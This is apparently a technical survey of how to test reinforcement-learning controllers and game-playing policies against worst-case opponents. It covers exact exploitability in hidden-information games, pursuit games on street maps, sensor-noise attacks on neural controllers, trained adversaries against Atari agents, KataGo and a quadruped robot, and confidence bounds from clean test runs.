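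A neural-network verification tool can handle a whole cell at once by proving which outputs a network can produce anywhere in a region of inputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses such a tool to find every action the controller might take in each cell. Some cells are guaranteed safe, and the others are inconclusive because an unsafe state may be reachable from them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) adds a probabilistic model of the surroundings, so that an extremely unlikely collision doesn't make the whole system count as unsafe.

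*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) rounds the state to a grid and works backwards from collisions. It repeatedly makes the grid finer until it either finds a real collision in the original system or proves safety, though only for the system with rounding.

### Exploitability and hidden information

The recursion above gives the worst result for one policy in one role. Researchers who compare training methods for two-player zero-sum games usually report exploitability, which covers both roles. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average payoff when the policies π₁ and π₂ meet. Then

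$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2)\ -\ \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

The maximum is what a best response gets against π₂, and the minimum is what π₁ gets against a best response. In rock, paper, scissors, a player that always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. One that picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 per game to an opponent that always plays paper. A player that picks all three equally often has an exploitability of zero. Some papers report NashConv, which leaves out the division by two. The two-car test measured only the attacker's side, because it did not include a search for the best attacker against the learned defender.

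Hidden information changes the calculation because the opponent must act the same way in states it can't tell apart. Suppose the audited policy holds a strong or a weak card with equal probability. It always bets with the strong card and bets a quarter of the time with the weak one. After a bet, the opponent can fold and lose 1, or call, which loses 2 against the strong card and wins 2 against the weak one.

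Four out of five bets come from the strong card, so calling averages 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2, and the best response is to fold and lose 1. A recursion over states would give a strategy of folding against the strong card and calling against the weak one, which averages −0.4, but no opponent can achieve that without seeing the card.

The recursion therefore has to run over information states. An information state is everything a player knows when it acts, and it usually fits many possible histories *h* of the game. The best response chooses one action for all of them:

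$$\text{best action} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} p(h)\, v(h, a)$$

The sum covers the histories that fit what the opponent knows. The weight p(h) is the probability that chance and the audited policy's choices lead to *h*, and v(h, a) is the opponent's average result if it plays *a* there and continues with its best response. The weights depend on the policy. If the policy bet half the time with the weak card, calling would average −0.67 and would be the best response.

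### Exact exploitability in five larger games

For years, researchers could easily compute exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a few cards. For larger games, they mostly ran matches between trained programs. Match results don't establish which program is hardest to beat, because program A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

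*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) comes with code that computes exact exploitability for five much larger games. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns bidding on what all four dice show. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex are 3-by-3 board games in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must pick another in the standard versions, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

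| Game | States | Information states | First player's value under best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

The state counts must be counts of move histories, because a tic-tac-toe board has fewer than 20,000 possible arrangements. Histories that lead to the same board can't all be merged, because the players may know different things about it.

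Each evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The program stores strategies in a compact form and computes payoffs as needed instead of keeping the full table in memory. For the board games, it splits the work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. For Liar's Dice, where all bids are public, it uses dynamic programming over the public history.

Rudolph and colleagues used these measurements to test a widespread belief. Many researchers thought that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well, fail in games with hidden information. They had developed specialised algorithms based on game theory instead. The study compared seven algorithms, all trained for 10 million steps:

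| Approach | Algorithm | Exploitability result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play: respond to the average of past policies | NFSP | Occasionally close to the best, usually worse |
| Double oracle: respond to an equilibrium mix of past responses | PSRO | Mostly poor, with some perfect runs in Dark Hex |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation: reduce regret at each information state | ESCHER | Poor in all five games |
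| Regularised self-play | R-NaD | Occasionally close to the best, usually worse |
| Generic policy gradient | PPO, PPG, MMD | Best overall, and about level with each other |

For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then retrained the five best settings with ten new seeds each. This took 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, 7,000 in total. None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the generic methods, and head-to-head matches gave similar results.

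The exploitability figures are exact for the policies tested, but the conclusion about which training methods are better is less certain. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues had also predicted the result and tuned the competing algorithms themselves, which is one reason they published every run. They say they have not established their hypothesis.

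Several 2026 papers use exact exploitability to evaluate their methods. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) note that good play with hidden information is often random, which makes it harder to estimate how good a single action was. Their method averages over the possible later actions instead of relying on the sampled ones. It reduced exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines in mid-sized games. In no-limit Texas hold'em, which is too large for an exact calculation, they report a positive win rate against Slumbot, a strong program.

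*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) scores machine-devised learning algorithms by exploitability, computed exactly in small and medium-sized games by going through the full game tree. Scoring them against a fixed opponent would be riskier. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn that candidates may adapt to that opponent's particular flaws.

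Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, used the code from Rudolph and colleagues to evaluate agents that train partly inside a learned model of the game. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, R-NaD with the learned model reached the final exploitability of plain R-NaD in about a quarter of the real game steps. The exact calculation was infeasible for two larger games, so they trained opponents against each frozen policy and reported the best result as a lower bound on NashConv. In one of them, the 13-card bidding game Goofspiel, the bound averaged 0.17 with the learned model and 0.36 without it, though results varied widely between runs. Direct matches showed no difference between the two.

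### Pursuit on a graph

Researchers can also compute optimal play in pursuit games if the players move between the nodes of a graph instead of driving freely. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study two pursuers chasing an evader on street maps. Each state consists of the positions of all three players, so a map with 200 nodes has 200³, or 8 million, states.

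Their algorithm starts from the states where the evader is already caught and works outwards. It fills a table D with the number of steps the pursuers need against the best evasion:

$$D(s_p, s_e) = 1 + \min_{s_p'}\ \max_{s_e'}\ D(s_p', s_e')$$

Here s_p and s_e are the positions of the pursuers and the evader, and a prime marks a position they can reach in one move. For example, in a corridor of five nodes, one pursuer starts at node 1 and the evader at node 5, and being on neighbouring nodes counts as a capture. The evader does best to stay at node 5, so the pursuer has to walk to node 4 and D is 3. On a ring of six nodes, a single pursuer that starts out of reach never catches an evader that keeps moving away, so D is infinite.

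The algorithm handles each state only once, but every extra pursuer multiplies the number of states by the number of nodes. When both sides move at once, the proof that the table is optimal assumes that the game has an equilibrium without randomised play. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *R2PS* that this assumption is unnecessary if the evader sees the pursuers' move before making its own.

Both papers use the table to test pursuers trained by reinforcement learning on other maps. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, the pursuers see everything, and optimal pursuers always catch the evader on the ten test maps, so any escape means the learned pursuers made a mistake. The two-car test could not show that the attacker's losses were due to mistakes. In *R2PS*, the pursuers see only two nodes away, while the evader sees the whole map and moves second, so an escape may be unavoidable.

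As with the optimal defender in the two-car game, the optimal evader is not necessarily the worst opponent for a learned policy. Both papers therefore also trained evaders directly against their pursuers. Here are the capture rates on five of the maps:

| Map | Full sight, optimal evader | Full sight, trained evader | Limited sight, optimal evader | Limited sight, trained evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
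| Times Square | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Sagrada Familia | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The Bund | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Sydney Opera House | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

With limited sight, the trained evader escaped more often than the optimal one on eight of the ten maps. At Times Square, an evader trained to exploit the pursuers escaped 73% of the time, although testing against the optimal evader alone would have suggested that the pursuers almost always succeed.

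With full sight, the trained evader was weaker than the optimal one on six maps. A best response can't be weaker, because it could copy the optimal evader. Training must therefore have failed to find the best response on the maps where the gap is too large to be chance, such as Sagrada Familia. Lu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these evaders are hard to train and suggest that their pursuers may be too strong. The lower of the capture rates against the two evaders is a better guide to the worst case, but the true worst-case rate may be lower still.

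Computing an exact best response to the pursuers with full sight looks feasible. The test maps have between 100 and 231 nodes, so there are at most 12.3 million joint positions. The tester would query the frozen pursuers once at each position and then run the one-player recursion for the evader. At a hundredth of a second per query, the queries for the largest map would take about a day and a half, or less if the network processed many positions together. The pursuers with limited sight also keep a running estimate of where the evader might be, which would have to be part of the state and would make the exact calculation far larger.

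### The least sensor noise that causes a failure

Exact methods can also handle an opponent with infinitely many choices if the controller has only a few actions. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest distortion of the controller's sensor readings that lets an opponent drive the system from a given start to an unsafe state.

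An opponent can distort a reading in infinitely many ways, but the distortion affects the next state only through the action the controller takes. At each state, a verification tool checks whether noise of a given size could make the network choose a particular action. Repeating the check with larger and smaller sizes narrows down the least noise needed for that action. The action the controller would take anyway needs no noise. This produces a tree with one branch per action at each state, each labelled with the least noise needed.

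A run's noise level is the largest noise on any of its steps. The search always follows the unexplored branch that needs the least noise, anywhere in the tree, and stops at the first unsafe state. Suppose that forcing a wrong turn at the first step needs 1% noise. Forcing a crash at the second step then needs 1.5%, compared with 2% if the first turn was correct. The search tries the branches that need no noise, then the 1% branch, then the 1.5% branch, where it finds the crash and stops before trying the 2% branch. The search would already have tried every branch on any route to a crash that needed less noise, so 1.5% is the minimum.

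Krish and colleagues tested four systems. The percentages are the largest error in any reading, relative to the range of that sensor:

| System | Actions | Failure | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | Within 500 feet of the other aircraft | 0.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin, formation flying | 16 | Within 150 feet of the lead aircraft | 7.2% |
| Cart Pole, balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | Pole tilts over 12° or cart leaves its track | 1.6% |
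| Lunar Lander | 4 | Lands outside the pad or drifts too far sideways | 0.1% |

Noise "under 1%", the level given in the abstract, caused failures in only two of the four systems. For the collision-avoidance system, 0.6% noise is an error of 385 feet in the measured distance. Every failure in the experiments took more than one bad reading, and in the two aircraft systems, most unsafe runs needed noise in more than three quarters of their steps.

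Each search gives a proven minimum for the noise that causes failure from one start state, to within 0.01% of the sensor range. That tolerance is a tenth of the Lunar Lander result. The proof relies on an accurate simulator and a correct verification tool, and it covers only runs up to a maximum length. Krish and colleagues limited the Cart Pole runs to 15 steps, so a longer run might fail with less noise. For collision avoidance, they ran the simulation backwards from collisions, which removes the need for a limit, but each minimum then applies to only one collision.

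Each figure in the table is the lowest across the start or collision states the researchers tried, so it is not a proven minimum for the whole system. For collision avoidance, they searched more widely using Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose where to look next. This search sometimes settled on 0.65% instead of the lowest known value, 0.63%.

The restriction to a few actions matters too. The formation-flying controller originally had continuous controls, and Krish and colleagues retrained it with four settings for the rudder and four for the throttle. When they fed the noisy readings to the original controller, the aircraft came close to the 150-foot limit, but no trial ended in a collision.

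They also used their exact results to evaluate other attacks on the Cart Pole controller across 50 trials in which the proven minimum was 1.6%. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65% but needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two attacks that choose when to interfere, one by a rule of thumb and one by planning ahead, never succeeded below 13%.

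## Greedy searches and trained opponents

In the board game Go, a player facing a deterministic program can choose their first ten moves in about 3 × 10²⁵ ways. No computer can simulate them all or store every position that might follow. For policies in games this large, testers simulate a small number of opponent sequences, which they choose with a rule or a second learner. Such a test can miss the worst case, and some methods can also overstate how bad it is.

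### Following every action that noise could cause

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests agents that play Atari games from screen images while an opponent adds slight noise to the pixels. As in the sensor-noise tests by Krish and colleagues, the noise matters only if it changes the agent's action. The agents collect points, so a low score in these tests means the audited policy did badly.

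Their strictest measure is the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. At each state, a verification tool computes the lowest and highest score that the network could give each action under the permitted noise. An action counts as possible if its highest score is at least as large as every action's lowest score. Here is an invented example:

| Action | Score without noise | Lowest score | Highest score | Possible |
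|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Down | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |

Under any permitted noise, moving down scores at most 0.7 and moving up scores at least 0.8, so the agent never moves down. The search simulates the other two actions and repeats the check at each state they lead to. The lowest total reward on any branch is the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. With two possible actions at each of 20 decisions, the search has to follow about a million sequences.

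If the policy and the game are deterministic, the true worst case can't be lower than this number, but it may be higher. The tool bounds each action's score separately, so the search may follow actions that no single noise pattern can cause. For example, the noise that raises "stay" to 1.1 might also raise "up" to 1.2, and the agent would still move up.

The Greedy Worst-Case Reward uses the same set of possible actions but follows only the one with the lowest noise-free score, which is "stay" in the example. It needs a single run, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the game.

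Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy search with the full search on the opening of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, by checking whether the agent still earned its first point. The two agreed on every episode at three noise levels and on 37 of 40 episodes at two others. In the remaining three episodes, the agent scored against the greedy search, but the full search found a way to prevent the point. This is encouraging but covers one agent and a short stretch of one simple game. The full search also gives a pessimistic bound instead of the true worst case, so some of the three disagreements may be due to actions that noise can't really cause.

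For the same reason, the greedy measure can be wrong in either direction. The search may miss a worse sequence or follow an impossible one. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one agent without special training scored 21 against a real noise attack and −21 on the greedy measure at the same noise level, so the two tests together don't narrow the range of possible scores.

### Why the lowest score can be a poor guide

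A greedy search uses the network's own values to decide which action is worst. If the network overrates a disastrous action, the search avoids it, and the same error might lead the agent to choose it.

In the two-car game, the learned defender already picks its moves greedily, so a greedy search would only reproduce the ordinary rollout. It would have found none of the losses that testing the listed sequences found.

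A greedy search can miss the worst case even with accurate values if those values assume no further interference. Suppose an agent is on course for 10 points and the opponent can interfere twice. If forced left, the agent loses 2 points and then returns to its route. If forced right, it loses only 1 point but ends up beside a pit, where another push would take away the remaining 9. The network correctly values the left turn at 8 and the right turn at 9, so a greedy opponent forces two left turns and the agent finishes with 6. An opponent that plans ahead forces a right turn and then pushes the agent into the pit, leaving it with 0. Minimax training, as in the two-car game, avoids this problem in principle because its values account for the opponent's later moves.

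Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, measured the difference on Atari agents. They compared a greedy attack, which pushes the agent towards the action its network values least, with two kinds of trained adversary. One kind learns to choose the noise for the whole image. The other learns only which action the agent should take, and a separate calculation finds noise that causes it. All three attacks had the same noise limit in each game, and both adversaries trained for the same number of steps:

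| Game | No attack | Greedy attack | Adversary that chooses the noise | Adversary that chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 96 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 15 | 34 | 9 |

Noise can make the Pong agent lose every point without exceeding the limit set for the greedy attack and the adversary that chooses the noise. A tester who used only the greedy attack would have judged the agent fairly robust, and one who used only that adversary would have judged it almost invulnerable.

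### Training an opponent against the frozen policy

A tester can train an opponent against the frozen policy with ordinary one-player reinforcement learning. The opponent's reward is the damage it does. The tester trains it for as long as the budget allows and then reports the policy's worst result.

This result can err in only one direction. If the opponent respects the rules of the test, every loss it causes is a real run in the simulator. In terms of the reach-avoid payoff, where a high number is bad for the attacker,

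$$\text{payoff against the trained opponent} \ \le\ \text{payoff against the best response}$$

The size of the gap is unknown, and the Atari results show that it can be very large. The adversary that chose the noise had the worst possible noise among its options, but it had to pick a value for every pixel and didn't learn to choose these values well in the time available.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best solution to their adversary's learning problem is the most damaging attack on the agent, but training may not find that solution. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their method reduced the agent's score only to −356, while the older adversary reduced it to −660.

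Training an agent against one adversary can also make it look safer than it is. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, an agent trained against the older adversary scored 3,765 against that adversary but only 220 against the new one. Retraining with the new adversary helped, although on another robot, Hopper, the retrained agent did worse against the older adversary (1,529) than against the new one (2,521). It therefore makes sense to run several kinds of adversary and report the lowest score.

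When a trained opponent finds no weaknesses in a policy, the tester can check the training method on a policy with known weaknesses. For instance, an opponent trained against the two-car attacker should stop it from every start where a fixed sequence already did. If it doesn't, the training is too weak for its failure to find weaknesses in other policies to be much evidence that they have none.

### Opponents that learn alongside the controller

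Many robotics researchers train the opponent and the controller together. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train a safety controller alongside an adversary that chooses disturbances within limits set by the designer. They tested it in a race-car simulator with a five-dimensional state, small enough to compare the learned policy with a numerical optimum. (They also use the controller in a runtime safety filter, which a later section covers.)

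Co-training gives the controller an opponent suited to its current weaknesses, but the two can cycle through the same strategies. For example, if the controller learns to block the left side, the opponent learns to go right. The controller then learns to block the right, and by the time the opponent returns to the left, the controller may have forgotten how to stop it. ISAACS limits this by keeping a leaderboard of past opponents. The controller has to beat these as well as the latest one, so it is less likely to forget how.

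*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* calls this a moving-target problem. The controller, the adversary and the value estimates change at once, and each learns from the others' errors. *MAGICS* (2024) partly addresses this with a training method that accounts for how each network's update affects the others. The paper proves that training converges locally to an equilibrium in which one side moves first and the other responds. The proof applies only when training starts near such an equilibrium, and the opponent there may still not be the worst one.

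### Checking learned opponents against dynamic programming

Teoh and colleagues tested ISAACS and their own method, MADR, on a pursuit game between two Dubins cars that is small enough for dynamic programming on a grid. The pursuer has three seconds to come within 0.36 metres of the evader. The audited policy controls the evader.

MADR trains one value network for both players. For each sampled state, it tries control sequences for one player while the other follows the current network. It does this in ten rounds of 100 sequences, refining the best one so far. It then reverses the roles, repeats the search, and trains the network on the best results. The method resembles the two-car sequence test, but it runs during training and uses a refined random sample instead of the full list.

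The researchers first compared how much of the state space each method considers lost for the evader. DeepReach is an older method that trains without these simulated sequences:

| Method | States classed as lost | Reported overlap with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 7.51% | 1.000 |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 |

The overlap of 0.928 makes ISAACS look better than it was. This figure must refer to the safe states, because 92.49% divided by 99.63% is 0.928. For the lost states, the overlap can be at most 0.37/7.51, or about 5%. The ISAACS network therefore missed at least 95% of the states from which a perfect pursuer would catch the evader. By the same calculation, the overlap for the lost states is at most 61% for DeepReach and 96% for MADR.

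The policies then played against each other from 100 starts where, according to dynamic programming, the evader can just barely escape. The table shows how often each pursuer caught each evader. MADR-FOLLOW is a version of the MADR pursuer that stays close to the evader when it can't yet force a capture.

| Evader | Dynamic programming pursuer | MADR-FOLLOW pursuer | MADR pursuer | DeepReach pursuer | ISAACS pursuer |
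|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 10% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| MADR | 17% | 13% | 17% | 1% | 7% |
| DeepReach | 71% | 70% | 58% | 45% | 63% |
| ISAACS | 60% | 56% | 55% | 20% | 32% |

The ISAACS pursuer caught the evader it was trained with 32% of the time, but the dynamic programming pursuer caught the same evader 60% of the time. Testing the evader only against its training partner would have missed almost half of the captures. As with the optimal evaders on the street maps, this optimal pursuer may not be the worst opponent, so the worst-case capture rate could be higher than 60%.

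The dynamic programming evader also lost 10% of its games against the dynamic programming pursuer, from starts where a perfect evader would never lose. This is presumably because of the grid and because the starts were close to the boundary. With 100 starts per pair, the difference between its 10% and MADR's 17% could also be due to chance.

Dynamic programming is no longer feasible in a larger, 20-dimensional game between two drones. In this game, the DeepReach pursuer caught the MADR evader in 0% of runs, a sampling-based planner in 1%, the ordinary MADR pursuer in 4%, and MADR-FOLLOW in 7%. The evader's worst-case capture rate is therefore at least about 7%, but nobody knows how much higher it might be.

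### Newer methods without adversarial training

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) replaces the contest between two learners with supervised learning. For each input, the program compares the network's value after the largest and smallest settings. It uses the better setting for each player as the training target, and the policies learn to reproduce these targets. Training starts at the end of the game and moves backwards in short time windows, so each window builds on one already finished.

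The paper compares this with co-training on a quadrotor that has to fly through a gate. The ISAACS network classified about 68% of states as safe, but its policy failed from all 100,000 sampled starting states. The new network classified 3.7% as safe, and its policy kept the quadrotor safe from 4.8% of the starting states. No policy could succeed from most of them, because gravity soon makes the quadrotor exceed its speed limit.

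Another test used the 2021 reach-avoid method behind the two-car controller. Two cars had to pass each other in a narrow gap, from starts where both could succeed. The 2021 method predicted success almost everywhere but achieved it in 3.5% of runs, while the new method succeeded in 99.7%. The older methods did badly in these comparisons, but in each case the researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a rival method.

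The choice of opponent also mattered in a pursuit game with two pursuers and one evader. The learned evader escaped in all 50 trials when each pursuer used a standard planner to reduce its own distance to the evader. The same evader lost 42% of the time against pursuers that had learned to cooperate, so its 50 escapes mainly reflected how weak the planners were.

### The blind spot in Go programs

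KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of their games. They won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing Go well. The main one, the cyclic adversary, gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

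More search didn't remove the weakness, as the adversary could still beat KataGo when it used ten million search simulations per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the flaw isn't limited to one network. An earlier adversary from the same project had won in a completely different way, which suggests one successful attack doesn't reveal all of a program's weaknesses.

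KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. These made up at most a few tenths of a percent of the training games, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But new adversaries kept beating them, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports:

| Adversary | KataGo network | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
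| Original cyclic adversary after more training | May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Gift adversary | December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| New cyclic adversary | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The win rates aren't directly comparable because KataGo used different amounts of search. The gift adversary uses a new trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, but it works less well when KataGo searches more. The new cyclic adversary is more worrying for the defence because it exploits the weakness that the extra training was meant to fix. A human expert could reproduce these attacks. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design, but newly trained adversaries beat both.

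The retrained KataGo would have passed a test that only replayed the original attack. After any repair, the tester therefore needs to train a new opponent against the repaired policy.

### Realistic limits for a walking robot

An opponent's limits matter as much as its skill. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One of the controllers had been part of a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. Shoving a robot with 10,000 newtons will knock it over whatever its controller does, so the researchers chose limits from their experience in the field:

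| What the adversary changes | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turn rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's measured orientation | ±3° on each axis |
| Force on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Each quantity could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so moving from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. The researchers also penalised abrupt changes during training. Without this penalty, the adversary switched rapidly between extremes, which real measurement errors rarely do.

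The 3° limit is well supported. Motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's estimate of its own orientation was already wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. With errors of up to 3° and misleading commands, the adversary made the robot lose its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory. When the researchers scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up in both. This doesn't prove that 2° is safe, because an adversary trained for the smaller limit might have found a better attack than the scaled-down one.

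No adversary that controlled only the commands, only the orientation errors or only the forces could make the robot fall. Adversaries that controlled any two of these made it fall, so testing one disturbance at a time would have missed these failures.

Random testing did no better on a simpler controller. Four kinds of random pushes, of up to 100 newtons along each axis, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained adversary succeeded every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also attacked the simulated robot with a joystick for five minutes each, and only three made it fall.

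The adversary's reward was critical. In the obvious zero-sum version, the adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward, and it never made the robot fall. A fall ends the run with a reward of zero, whereas a stumbling robot keeps collecting penalties, so the adversary earned more by keeping it upright. Shi and colleagues would have reported a robust controller if they had relied on this adversary. They instead penalised the adversary for every step the robot survived and gave it extra reward for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors.

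They then retrained the competition controller, replacing random disturbances with the adversary's attacks 5% of the time. A new adversary couldn't make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. This is good evidence of improvement, since the same kind of adversary had beaten the original. But each adversary tends to settle on one attack, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness. In a demonstration with the simpler controller, the first adversary learned to push the robot to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes better, but a second adversary beat it by pushing to the right.

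### Opponents that are too strong

Most of these searches risk missing the worst case. A tester can also overstate the danger by allowing disturbances that could never happen.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that this is a particular problem when the simulator is a neural network. An adversary that can alter the network's predictions may push it towards physically impossible futures. Their example is a Dubins car with a fault that sometimes reverses the steering. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. But if the adversary can choose any prediction close to the network's own, it can make the simulated car swerve into the obstacle, so the safe action looks dangerous.

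Seo and Bajcsy restrict the adversary to predictions that resemble real transitions and use held-out data to set how strict this restriction is. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

Excessive strength also causes trouble when the adversary takes part in training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. If the adversary can fully scramble what an agent sees or does on the bridge, no policy can cross it, and the agent may learn to stay away from the goal altogether. They therefore weaken the attack wherever it would make the task hopeless. For an action worth Q_normal without an attack and Q_worst under the strongest one, the best possible policy must still be able to earn

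$$Q \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

With values of 10 and 0 and α = 0.3, the attack must leave the agent able to get at least 3 points. In a small grid world, an agent trained against the strongest attack avoided the goal, while one trained with this limit reached it.

A tester who wants to know what a determined enemy could do may find the limit a drawback, because an attack can't be ruled out just for being unbeatable. The limit makes more sense when the aim is to find mistakes that a better controller could have avoided.

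### Comparing the methods

In this table, "understates" means that an opponent from the stated class might do more damage than the test found. The entries assume an accurate simulator. If the class includes impossible disturbances, any of these methods can overstate the real-world danger.

| Method | Opponent class | Cost | Error in the worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed sequence | Fixed actions with a hold interval | Exponential in the number of decisions | None for the list in a single round; understates for an opponent free to switch at any time |
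| Exact best response | Any opponent in a finite game | One pass over all states or histories | None; a grid over continuous states can err either way |
| Absolute Worst-Case Reward | Bounded noise in what the policy observes | Exponential in the number of decisions | Overstates, unless the bounds are tight |
| Greedy Worst-Case Reward | Bounded noise in what the policy observes | One run per start | Can err either way |
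| Adversary trained against the frozen policy | Any behaviour within the set limits | One training run per adversary | Understates, sometimes severely |
| Adversary trained alongside the controller | Any behaviour within the set limits | Part of the controller's training | Understates; in the Dubins pursuit game it missed almost half of the captures |
| Matches against opponents from other methods | Whatever opponents are available | A few hundred runs | Understates |
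| Random disturbances | Any behaviour within the set limits | As many runs as the tester can afford | Understates; it found no falls in 1,000 trials on the walking robot |

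## How far a clean result reaches

A test is clean when the audited policy succeeds against every listed opponent sequence. Write J(s₀, π, d) for the payoff when the policy π starts from state s₀ and the opponent plays the sequence *d*, and *L* for the list. A clean test proves that

$$J(s_0, \pi, d) < 0 \quad \text{for every } d \in L$$

A clean result means that no listed sequence beats this policy from this start in this simulator. This claim needs no statistics because the tester has run every case it covers. It doesn't cover a defender that changes action within a hold interval. In the two-car procedure, the claim is also weaker if the first round left unfinished runs, because the second round continues only the worst of them.

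The result applies only to the exact version of the policy that was tested, so it no longer applies after any further training. Moving the same network to different hardware can also affect the result, because a tiny rounding difference can reverse a near tie between two actions and send the attacker the other way. Replaying some of the runs on the new hardware is an easy way to check for this.

### What 500 clean starts say about the others

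Suppose a tester draws 500 start states at random, runs the whole list from each and finds no failures. If the policy loses to some listed sequence from a fraction *p* of all starts, the chance of 500 clean results is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, since a higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For *N* starts the bound is close to 3/*N*. Here is what it costs in the two-car game if every start needs both rounds, at a million simulation steps per second:

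| Clean starts | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 44 seconds |
| 500 | 0.60% | 7 minutes |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | 1.2 hours |
| 50,000 | 0.0060% | 12 hours |

Physical tests are far slower. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the formula above, the company would need about 300 million miles without an at-fault crash to be 95% confident that its cars cause fewer than one crash per 100 million miles.

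A rate below 0.6% can still mean many losing states, up to 68,000 on the grid of 11.4 million starts that Hsu and colleagues used for their rollouts. The bound also doesn't establish whether the attacker beats the whole list from any particular untested state. The tester has to run the list from that state to find out.

The 0.6% bound also depends on how the tester drew the starting states. If no start is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use could be up to ten times the bound, or 6%. If a defender can choose the start, the bound doesn't limit the failure rate, because the defender can choose one of the losing states every time.

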